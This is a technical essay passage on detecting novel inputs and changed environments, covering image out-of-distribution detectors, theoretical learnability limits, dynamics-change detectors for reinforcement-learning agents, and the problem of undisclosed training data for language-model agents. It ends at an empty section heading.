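A generative model learns the distribution of the training images without needing classes. It gives each image *x* a probability density *p*(*x*), and the novelty score is −log *p*(*x*). This score can fail badly, even though it seems to measure familiarity directly. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that comparing likelihoods can't identify a model's training set or inputs like it. In the best-known case, models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles (the CIFAR-10 dataset) gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the new data is "simpler" than the training data.

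One explanation is that the densest point of a distribution can be a very unusual sample from it. Suppose a model treats an image as 1,000 pixels that vary independently around mid-grey, each following a normal distribution. A completely mid-grey image has the highest density, but the model would almost never generate one, because all 1,000 pixels would have to land very close to mid-grey at once. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed testing whether likelihoods are typical of the training data, which also flags unusually high ones. Their test detected the novel data in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

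Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to likelihood on more general grounds. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image is novel depend on the ratio *p*(*x* | novel) / *p*(*x* | familiar), and a model of familiar data gives only the denominator. In their example, each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for novel ones. A perfect model of the familiar data detects the novel inputs with an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, scores 0.92 because it ranks larger numbers as less familiar, but it would do terribly if the novel inputs were centred on −2.

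A similar conflict appeared in real image features. The Mahalanobis score is equivalent to a generative model that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features. Gradually replacing the fitted covariance matrix with one that has equal variance in every direction made the model fit familiar data less well but detect novel images better.

### Atypical features

Li and colleagues argue that scores from classifiers also fail to measure the probability that an image came from a different distribution. Mahalanobis distance measures whether the image's features are atypical, and maximum softmax probability (MSP) measures whether its label is uncertain.

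In their simplest demonstration, a classifier trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was right 95% of the time on those classes. When they showed it dogs, the features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, because it had never been trained to tell the two apart. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues tested two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, all trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The novel images came from *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), which contains classes outside those 1,000, and from collections of textures and of plants and animals. For each pairing of network and collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that, unlike a real detector, learned from examples of both familiar and novel features. On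 the harder collections, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but it is an estimate, because a detector with a curved boundary might separate some images that a linear one can't.

Even when the features contained the necessary information, the detectors often failed to use it. Li and colleagues reduced the features to their principal components (the directions in which the combined familiar and novel features vary most). They tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 components and kept the number that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

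The two-feature network shows why irrelevant features make detection so much worse. Suppose novel images resemble pallets except that their second feature is shifted by four standard deviations, as in image B. If the features are normally distributed, the distance to pallets detects the novel images with an AUROC of 0.99. If we add 398 independent features that the novelty doesn't affect, each adds random variation to every image's score, and the AUROC drops to about 0.65.

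An engineer can't discard the irrelevant features in advance, because different kinds of unfamiliar input affect different features. When Li and colleagues kept only the 32 components that best revealed images from ImageNet-OOD, detection improved for those images but got worse for textures and for plants and animals. Similarly, choosing the features that best reveal unfamiliar trolleys could make a warehouse robot worse at detecting smoke.

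*MOOD* (2026) repeated the oracle test on models that predict the properties of materials. In two of five tasks, a classifier trained on novel examples beat the average detector by about 0.08 in AUROC. In the other three, even that classifier did no better than chance, so on average the features contained no further signal that a better detector could use.

### Uncertain labels

A classifier can also be uncertain about familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, which spreads the probability among those classes and lowers the MSP. Logit-based scores separated these familiar photographs from the novel images in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

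The opposite error, confidence about novel images, was more common. Across 14 models, Li and colleagues found average miss rates above 60% for scores based on logits. On the "striped" texture class, the detectors did no better than chance.

They report even higher miss rates for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, at over 95% on one new dataset, SNLI, and over 92% on another. SNLI has the same three possible answers as the training data, so a confident model may have been right about many of its sentences. If so, failing to detect that they were unfamiliar did little harm.

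### Ensembles, outlier exposure and larger models

Engineers have tried many ways to improve these detectors, including training an ensemble of models and treating disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. This disagreement reflects uncertainty about which model is correct, which shrinks as the models train on more familiar data, even though novel inputs remain just as possible. Li and colleagues tested the idea with a statistical approximation that represents many possible versions of a classifier's last layer. Detection got worse as they added training data, and approached the performance of a single ordinary model.

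Another method, outlier exposure, adds unrelated images to the training data and teaches the classifier to be uncertain about them. This improved detection on most of the image collections of new classes that Li and colleagues tried, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes. For the robot, that could mean noticing more unknown objects but recognising fewer pallets in dim light.

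A classifier can instead have an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained one to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to porcupines.

Detection improves slowly as models get larger and train on more data. The largest model Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on internet images. Its oracle still had an error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best real detector did clearly worse.

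Some poor detection results come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that counted one of the model's own training classes as novel. Removing that class raised detection AUROC from 0.326, far worse than chance, to 0.911. The paper distinguishes this error from the problem Li and colleagues identified, and also found the same kind of gap between detectors and an oracle on its own data.

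### When familiar and novel inputs overlap

There are also theoretical limits on what a detector can learn from familiar data alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error rate. It must do this for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration and every proportion of novel inputs. They prove that, under mild conditions, no algorithm can do this if the familiar and novel distributions overlap.

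Suppose 20% of familiar images and 50% of novel ones show an empty aisle, and nothing in these images indicates which group they belong to. All other images are easy to identify as familiar or novel. The detector can either flag every empty aisle or accept every one.

| Share of images that are novel | Error rate if it flags empty aisles | Error rate if it accepts them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 5% |
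| 50% | 10% | 25% |

The better choice depends on how common novel images will be. Familiar images contain no information about that, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result for cases where the distributions don't overlap at all but the novel one could lie anywhere outside the familiar one. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of novel inputs. The problem also arises under AUROC in the example with single numbers, because the best ranking for novel inputs centred on 2 is the exact reverse of the best ranking for those centred on −2, and an algorithm can't tell from familiar data which to use.

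These theorems rule out an algorithm that works for every kind of novelty, but a detector can still do well on a particular kind. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable under several narrower conditions and conclude that it is feasible for images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training data.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give a more optimistic answer in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They allow the amount of data needed to vary from one distribution to another, with no fixed limit. Detection is then learnable if every novel input is more than some known distance *τ* from the familiar distribution. The detector flags anything further than *τ* from all of its training examples. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region. To rely on this guarantee,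 an engineer has to know that the gap exists and how wide it is. In the three-class example, there was no such gap between dogs and cats in the network's features.

### Detecting likely errors instead

The strongest reply to all these results is that operators need to know whether the model is about to make a mistake, not which distribution an image came from. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) propose judging a detector by how well it discards incorrect predictions. They found that a detector that is very good at detecting novelty can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing detectors on novelty doesn't identify the best one for catching errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) discusses this distinction for aircraft that use cameras to land.

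The change of target matters because detectors react strongly to harmless changes. *ImageNet-OOD* found that the detectors it tested scored corrupted images of known classes as less familiar than images of new classes. The robot's detector might therefore react more to green walls than to a strange machine in the aisle. If the classifier still labels everything correctly, an alarm about the walls counts as a success in a test of novelty detection but as a mistake in a test of error detection.

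*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a detector should flag images whose appearance has changed, because they may no longer contain enough information for a correct answer. Some researchers hold instead that models should learn to cope with all changes of appearance. A test based on errors resolves this disagreement case by case, because a blurred photograph needs an alarm only if the blur makes the model wrong.

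Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared scores by the error rate among the images a detector accepts, averaged over all possible thresholds. For a vision transformer tested on wildlife photographs with unfamiliar variation within known classes, this average was 7.1% for maximum softmax probability (MSP) and 17.0% for Mahalanobis distance. When the novel images were house-number digits from classes left out of training, Mahalanobis distance did better, at 12.4% against 14.7% for MSP. No published method they tested beat MSP across the whole range of realistic changes.

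Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding had worsened MSP's results in earlier comparisons. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many very high probabilities to exactly 1, so the images with those probabilities can't be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting a vision transformer's errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

An engineer can also combine both kinds of score. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accepts a prediction only if one score rates the image as familiar and MSP rates the answer as reliable. The method was evaluated by F1 score, where 100 would mean accepting every familiar image, classifying each correctly and rejecting every novel one. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the best additional score raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2 when the novel images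 were very different from the familiar ones, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 when they were similar.

Those figures use the best thresholds for each test, which an operator wouldn't know. In a more realistic trial, Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds using one set of novel images and tested them on another. Using two scores still helped slightly, with an F1 of 26.0 against 24.9 for the better single score, but thresholds chosen for the second set would have given 31.9.

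Detecting errors from a model's confidence can miss unfamiliar inputs. A model that knows only aeroplanes, cats and trucks is wrong about every dog, but its confidence won't reveal this if the dog's features match a cat's. Novelty can be a better warning sign than low confidence. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested a model that judges whether recordings of brain activity are normal. The model's accuracy fell almost to chance on altered recordings. A dedicated novelty detector separated these from familiar recordings extremely well, but maximum softmax probability (MSP), the model's confidence in its top prediction, could not.

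An agent can also mislabel an object and still complete its task. For example, a robot that mistakes a trolley for a shelf may still steer around it. Both kinds of score miss the slippery floor, as do other measures based on single images.

### Results on recent benchmarks

Detectors have improved, most of all on images that look very different from the training data. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared a new score with MSP on five standard collections, using one vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The average miss rate was 57.9% with MSP and 39.2% with the new score. On the hardest collection, the new score's miss rate was still 70.0%, compared with 80.9% for MSP.

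Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from ImageNet's labelling errors. They looked for photographs that the original labellers had assigned to one of the 1,000 classes but that belong to none, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled as an electric ray. They kept 655 images that annotators could assign to a specific class outside the 1,000. These images are hard to tell from familiar ones because people had already mistaken them for known classes.

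For each collection, the table shows their result for the best of 21 detectors with EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight ImageNet classifiers they tested.

| Novel images | Lowest miss rate | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO, a checked set of new classes | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

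For the same classifier, the best detector is therefore nearly perfect at detecting unfamiliar plants but poor at detecting mislabelled fish. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the best detector varied between collections and an operator would have to choose one without knowing which inputs would appear.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with class names. They added names outside the 1,000 known classes and flagged an image as novel if it matched the added names too well. When a language model generated the names of about 20 close relatives of each known class, the lowest miss rate was 51.3%. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the novel objects, it fell to 6.0%. The models' features contained most of the information needed to recognise these images as novel, but using it required knowing in advance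 what the novel objects would be.

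## Detecting changes in how the environment responds

Every image of the slippery floor can look normal, so a detector has to compare each action with its result to find the change. The travel-booking agent has the same problem if a button that used to hold a seat now charges the customer's card immediately, but the page looks the same.

An agent's actions also determine what evidence a detector gets. A robot that never brakes hard, for example, gives the detector no evidence about the floor's grip. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent may not meet a change immediately, and that the change may become apparent only after several actions.

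### Changed observations and changed dynamics

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between sensory and semantic anomalies. A sensory anomaly, such as a smudge on the camera lens, alters the agent's observations but not the environment's dynamics. A semantic anomaly, such as a polished floor, changes the dynamics. The two can look alike in a recording because an agent that acts on false readings soon ends up in unusual places.

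Changes to the dynamics seem to be harder to detect than sensor faults. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, tested four detectors on seven simulated tasks. They corrupted the agents' sensors in four ways and altered the dynamics in four others, such as adding wind or changing gravity. The average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for the sensor faults, depending on the task, but between 0.77 and 0.83 for the altered dynamics. The altered dynamics also tended to lower the agents' scores more. An agent that lands a spacecraft, for example, normally scored 213.5 points, but averaged about 147 with faulty sensors and 104 with altered dynamics.

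### Predicting the next state

Boult and colleagues compared two versions of CartPole by measuring how far apart the next observations were after the same action. A working agent can make a similar comparison with a dynamics model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The engineer trains the network on states, actions and next states recorded in the training environment. In the new environment, the detector uses the network's prediction error as its novelty score. The engineer sets the alarm threshold from familiar runs, as for image detectors.

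Suppose the warehouse robot starts braking at a speed of 1.5 metres a second. On the old floor, where the coefficient of friction is 0.6, the model correctly predicts that the robot will slow to 0.91 metres a second after a tenth of a second. On the new floor, where the coefficient is 0.2, the robot is still moving at 1.30 metres a second, so the prediction is off by 0.39. If the model's errors in the old warehouse had a standard deviation of 0.05, this error is nearly eight standard deviations, and the alarm can sound a tenth of a second into the skid. While the robot drives at a steady speed, the model predicts equally well on both floors, so its errors don't reveal the change.

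Some outcomes are random even in a familiar environment. If dust makes the robot slide in one stop out of fifty, a model that always predicts the average outcome will give every slide a high score. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023, combines several networks that each predict a range of outcomes. One version of it draws sample predictions from all the networks and scores a step by the smallest error,

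min ‖*s′* − *ŝ*‖²,

where *s′* is the actual next state and the minimum runs over all the sampled predictions *ŝ*. A slide then gets a low score if any of the samples included one.

Averaging errors over many steps can reveal a smaller change, but it takes time. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, tested this on emergency braking in a driving simulator. Increasing the car's acceleration by 10% sometimes made the trained agent hit the obstacle, and their detector recognised the change with an AUROC of 0.82. It recognised heavy rain at sunset, which made the agent overestimate its distance from the obstacle, with an AUROC of 0.93. However, the detector needed more than 50 steps of a tenth of a second each, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in that time.

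Averaging prediction error over variables can hide a change in how the environment responds. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, trained a driving agent in simulation, together with a world model that predicts future observations and rewards. When they moved both to a real one-tenth-scale car, the average prediction error immediately rose sharply. After the agent had adapted to the real car, they put socks on its rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average error barely changed. Only the error for one variable, the speed at which the car was turning, showed a clear peak.

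An engineer could give each variable its own threshold, but this would cause more false alarms. With 20 independent variables and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, about 18% of familiar steps would trigger at least one alarm. Domberg and Schildbach also monitored errors in the predicted reward, which are more closely related to the task. Zollicoffer and colleagues prefer not to rely on falling rewards, because by the time rewards fall in a dangerous setting, it may be too late to recover.

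### Adding up small errors

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, argues that detectors need to catch shifts in the data as a whole as well as unusual individual inputs. The cumulative-sum method (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, detects lasting shifts by keeping a running total of the errors:

*S_t* = max(0, *S_{t−1}* + *z_t* − *k*).

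Here *z_t* is the latest error, measured in standard deviations above its normal average. The slack *k* is a small amount subtracted at each step so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The alarm sounds when *S_t* exceeds a threshold *h*.

With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 8, an error that stays one standard deviation above normal adds 0.5 to the total at each step and triggers the alarm on the 17th. A detector that responds only to a single error three standard deviations above normal would take about 44 steps on average to detect the same shift, if the errors are normally distributed. An isolated error four standard deviations above normal adds 3.5 to the total, and the next seven normal steps subtract it again.

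*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) used these settings for a simulated walking robot. The robot was still learning, so its normal error kept changing. Yang therefore compared each error with the previous 100 readings instead of a fixed average. In three runs, the alarm came within 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, or about two to ten readings at one reading every 100 frames. There were no false alarms before the change.

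A moving average adapts to slow changes, so brakes that wear out over several months might never trigger the alarm. Yang left gradual changes to future work. The method also has to start during normal operation. If the floor is slippery from the robot's first minute at a new site, the moving average already includes the slippery floor's effect, so the engineer has to compare errors with those from the training warehouse instead.

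The operator also can't tell from an alarm alone how to respond. After gravity doubled, Yang's robot recovered much better if it discarded most of its old training data. After gravity rose by only half, the robot returned to roughly its earlier score of 900 if it kept all the data, but reached only about 716 if it discarded data.

### Patterns over several steps

A detector that checks prediction errors one step at a time can miss a disturbance that follows a pattern over time. Nasvytis and colleagues trained agents with random noise in their observations, then made the noise at each step depend on the noise one or two steps earlier, without changing its strength. A smudge on a lens also creates related errors from one image to the next. PEDM averaged an AUROC of only 0.59 on these changes.

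The paper's own detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten values of each variable and calculates hundreds of statistics, such as the number of peaks and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. An isolation forest then splits the statistics repeatedly at random values and gives a high anomaly score to cases that need few splits to separate from the rest. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 tests with this kind of noise in the observations.

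Nasvytis and colleagues also combined PEDM and DEXTER with CUSUM to produce alarms. For DEXTER, they recorded the highest running total in each familiar episode and chose a threshold that about 1% of those episodes would exceed. The table shows how the detectors performed when the dynamics of CartPole changed.

| Change in CartPole | AUROC, PEDM | AUROC, DEXTER | Steps to alarm, PEDM | Steps to alarm, DEXTER |
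|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change in mass | 0.60 | 0.75 | 151.3 | 46.2 |
| Large change in mass | 0.90 | 0.66 | 2.9 | 50.9 |
| Weak added force | 0.59 | 0.72 | 127.1 | 48.2 |
| Strong added force | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 200.0 |

PEDM detected severe changes almost at once, while DEXTER was better at detecting mild ones. The 200 steps in the last row mean that DEXTER raised no alarm before the episodes ended. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both kinds of detector together.

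### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction bounds the chance that the next error on familiar data exceeds a threshold set from earlier ones, whatever the shape of the error distribution. If the threshold is the 950th smallest of 999 earlier errors, that chance is at most 5%, provided the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000.

This assumption, which follows from what statisticians call exchangeability, can fail for a working robot. Successive errors in one run tend to resemble each other, and errors from a quiet shift may not represent those from the evening rush. Even when the guarantee holds, a 5% false alarm rate at ten checks a second means about 30 false alarms a minute.

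In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) claim a different guarantee, that their detector will catch a chosen share of novel transitions. They train five networks to reconstruct each state given the one before it. The detector flags a transition only if all five reconstruction errors are at or above a threshold taken from familiar runs. To catch 95% of novel transitions, they set the threshold at the 5th percentile of errors on those runs.

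For a single network, this works if errors in the new environment tend to be at least as large as familiar ones. Testing on familiar data can't confirm that. For example, a jammed robot that stays in one place might be very easy to reconstruct and so produce unusually small errors. With a threshold this low, a single network would also flag about 95% of familiar transitions. Requiring five networks to agree reduces both false alarms and detections. If five independent networks each flag 95% of novel transitions, all five will flag only 77% of them.

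Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high detection rate comes with a high false-positive rate. Their detector still ranked transitions fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.81 for altered environments in four simulated tasks, and it beat PEDM in all four.

Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid a hand-set threshold, because choosing one requires some idea of what changes to expect. They compare the world model's predictions with and without its memory of earlier steps. Memory should make predictions much better in familiar conditions, and the detector raises an alarm when that advantage disappears. Without a threshold to adjust, the engineer has no direct way to set the false-alarm rate.

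### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on one trained agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The agent observes eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, and can fire one of three engines or do nothing. Each detector learned from 30 normal flights. Mittag and colleagues then tested nine kinds of change on 20 flights each, introducing the change at step 166 of a 500-step flight. They added five, such as sensor noise, to recordings of normal flights. They made the other four during the flight, because a jammed engine or altered dynamics affects where the spacecraft goes next.

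| Detector | What it scores | Average AUROC | Average false-positive rate at 95% detection | Average steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in the predicted next state | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | Statistics of recent steps | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | How rare the state is | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Differences between several predictions | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
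| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the input | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the familiar average | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast similar flight paths separate | 0.539 | 74.2% | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from normal | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

PEDM had the best average AUROC, but catching 95% of the changed steps meant flagging 38% of normal ones. AUROC also varied widely with the type of change. The best detector for each type scored at least 0.998 on sensor noise, missing readings and shuffled readings, but only 0.697 on delayed observations.

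The hardest change to detect enlarged the spacecraft's movements only on steps when the agent fired the main engine. A slippery floor is a similar change, since it matters mainly when the robot brakes or turns. PEDM was again the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.636, but it raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights. The AUROC probably understates how well PEDM detects the altered steps, because the scoring counts every step after the change began as changed, even when the main engine was off. If the engine fired on a quarter of the steps, a detector that identified all of those perfectly and scored the rest at random would have an AUROC of only 0.625.

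Detection also depends on the size of the change. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when Mittag and colleagues made all movements 1.15 times as large, and 0.927 when they made them 2.2 times as large.

### Late alarms and lucky ones

PEDM took an average of 271.9 steps to raise an alarm, out of the 334 that remained after the change. Mittag and colleagues counted a missed alarm as 334 steps, so the average combines late alarms with missed ones. PEDM's threshold was the highest error in a set of normal flights, and most errors after a change stayed below it. A lower threshold would have made PEDM faster but also caused more false alarms.

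The detector based on time-series features raised an alarm after only 49.2 steps, with nearly the same AUROC. But a fast alarm may be luck, because a detector that flags 1% of normal steps at random will raise one after about 100 steps on average even if nothing has changed. On delayed observations, the time-series detector raised its alarm after 72.6 steps, although its AUROC of 0.533 was barely better than chance.

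Its speed was more meaningful when all movements were enlarged. It had an AUROC of 0.899 and raised the alarm after 26.9 steps, while PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 but took 297.3 steps. This comparison of speed isn't fair, however, because the thresholds give the two detectors different false-alarm rates.

### Matching scores by time step

Researchers often calculate AUROC by comparing scores from before and after a change in the same episode. But a landing looks different near the ground than high above it, even when nothing is wrong. Mittag and colleagues found that the Lyapunov detector's scores tended to rise during normal flights. When they compared early and late steps of flights without any change, the detector still had an AUROC of 0.812.

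They therefore compared each step after a change with the same-numbered step of a normal flight that began under the same conditions. The Lyapunov detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so its earlier score had come mainly from detecting how late in the flight a step was. PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. An operator can do the same in a warehouse by comparing errors from the evening rush with errors from earlier evening rushes.

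### DEEDEE and its two features

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) showed that a detector can work with far fewer features than DEXTER, which calculates 794 for each variable. DEEDEE uses the average of the last ten values and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones. The average shows a shift in level, such as a robot that always stops too far forward, and the similarity shows a change in short-term behaviour, such as a new wobble. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

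DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 23 of 24 tests on noise with a pattern in time. PEDM did better on four of five severe changes to the dynamics of a simulated robot arm. When one of these changes added a strong force, PEDM scored 0.98 and DEEDEE scored 0.65. Similarly, in the lunar lander tests, time-series features worked best on three kinds of corrupted observation, while PEDM worked best on all three changes that scaled the spacecraft's movements.

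Aljaafari and colleagues report no detection delays or false-positive rates, so their results don't show whether DEEDEE would warn an operator in time. They also compared steps before and after a change without matching them by time. This probably matters less for CartPole, where the agent does the same thing throughout, than for a landing. But it means nobody can use the published scores to rank DEEDEE against the lunar-lander detectors.

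### From simulated tasks to a real warehouse

In a simulator, researchers can repeat the same episode with and without a change, and they know exactly when the change began. This makes simulated tasks useful for comparing detectors and for finding flaws like the one in the Lyapunov detector. Poor results are also informative, because a detector that struggles with eight precise readings from one spacecraft will probably struggle with a warehouse robot's cameras.

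Good test results are weaker evidence about real deployments. Mittag and colleagues tested one agent in one environment and say that image-based and partly observed environments need further work. A warehouse also contains people and forklifts whose movements a dynamics model can't predict accurately even on an ordinary day. Because the model's normal errors are larger there, the engineer has to raise the threshold, which makes a slippery floor harder to detect.

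False alarms are frequent even in simple tasks. Danesh and Fern's detectors raised alarms on roughly 10% of normal steps, or about one a second for a robot that checks ten times a second. Danesh and Fern consider this far too many for practical use and call for an improvement of several orders of magnitude.

A model trained in a simulator can also make larger prediction errors simply because it has moved to the real world. The one-tenth-scale car's prediction error surged when it moved to the real track, before anyone had changed its wheels. A warehouse robot with such a model might raise alarms in every real building, including those where it works well. To find out what is new about a particular warehouse, the engineer needs a record of the real robot's normal errors in a building where it already works reliably.

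## New environments for language-model agents

An engineer can usually look up what a warehouse robot trained on. The travel-booking agent relies on a language model that trained on vast amounts of text, then on further examples and practice tasks, and the model's developer has probably published little about any of them. An airline that buys the agent can describe its own website in detail but has no training record to compare it with.

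### Undisclosed training data

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41, and training data was among the topics companies were most secretive about. IBM scored 95, so fuller disclosure is possible, but xAI and Midjourney scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. A model's high test score may therefore come partly from questions that were in its training data, and outsiders can't tell how much.

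Developers of models with downloadable weights disclose hardly any more about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source asks for. There are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data (Orr, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, 2026). But a summary might show that the data includes travel websites without showing whether any of them charged a customer's card at the first click.

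Even a developer with all the training data can't compare all of it with a new environment. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), calculating the similarity between every training document and every benchmark question isn't practical, so the paper uses a classifier to predict it. Many agents also practise in simulated environments, and a full comparison would need a record of what each action did there.

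### Word frequencies in open training data

Researchers can get around the secrecy by training their own models on public text. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, did this with four public collections and models of 0.4 to 3.4 billion parameters. They measured how far each collection was from a benchmark by the cross-entropy of their word frequencies,

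−Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*),

where *Q*(*w*) is the share of the benchmark's words that are *w*, and *P*(*w*) is the same share in the training text. Suppose a benchmark consists of equal numbers of the words "flight" and "refund". If "flight" makes up 1/256 of the training text and "refund" 1/1,024, the result is the average of 8 and 10, or 9 bits. If "refund" were four times rarer, it would be 10 bits.

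On all ten benchmarks, models were more accurate when the word frequencies in their training text were closer to those in the benchmark. Because the text collections also differ in quality, Kim and colleagues then worked within a single collection. They kept the documents whose words best matched seven benchmarks and trained on the same total amount of text each time. Accuracy on those seven rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit reduction in the distance between word frequencies, while accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend.

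This is good evidence that distance from training text can predict performance, but the test conditions favoured this result. The models answered multiple-choice questions by picking the option to which they assigned the highest probability, which ties accuracy closely to word frequencies. An agent instead has to carry out a sequence of actions. Word counts also ignore order, so this measure treats "hold the seat then charge the card" and "charge the card then hold the seat" as identical.

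### Perplexity as a substitute

If the training data is unavailable, researchers often use the model itself as a record of it. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. Perplexity measures how improbable the model finds a text:

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p_i*),

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p_i* is the probability of token *i*. If the model gives half of the tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/32, the perplexity is 8. A high value suggests that the training data contained little similar text.

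In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption with OLMo, a model whose training data is public. They searched the data for the word sequences in each test statement and found that perplexity closely tracked how often those sequences occurred.

They then tested whether unfamiliar wording degrades models' knowledge. For each version of the wording, they trained a small classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. With Llama 3.1 8B and simple factual statements, the classifier's AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original wording. Typos and unusual word order raised perplexity and lowered the AUROC roughly in proportion. Translation into French or Spanish lowered the AUROC more but did not measurably raise perplexity. The classifier was also not reliably more robust on familiar topics. Its performance fell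 sharply on US history questions, which had low perplexity, but held up better on electrical engineering questions, which had higher perplexity.

Low perplexity can also accompany a wrong answer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves this for a wide class of language models. If such a model is confident and correct on a long enough input, there is another input on which it is wrong even though its log-perplexity is close to zero.

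Computing perplexity also requires the model's token probabilities, which a provider may withhold. And an operator can't tell from a page's perplexity that its booking button now charges the card immediately.

### Requests from new users

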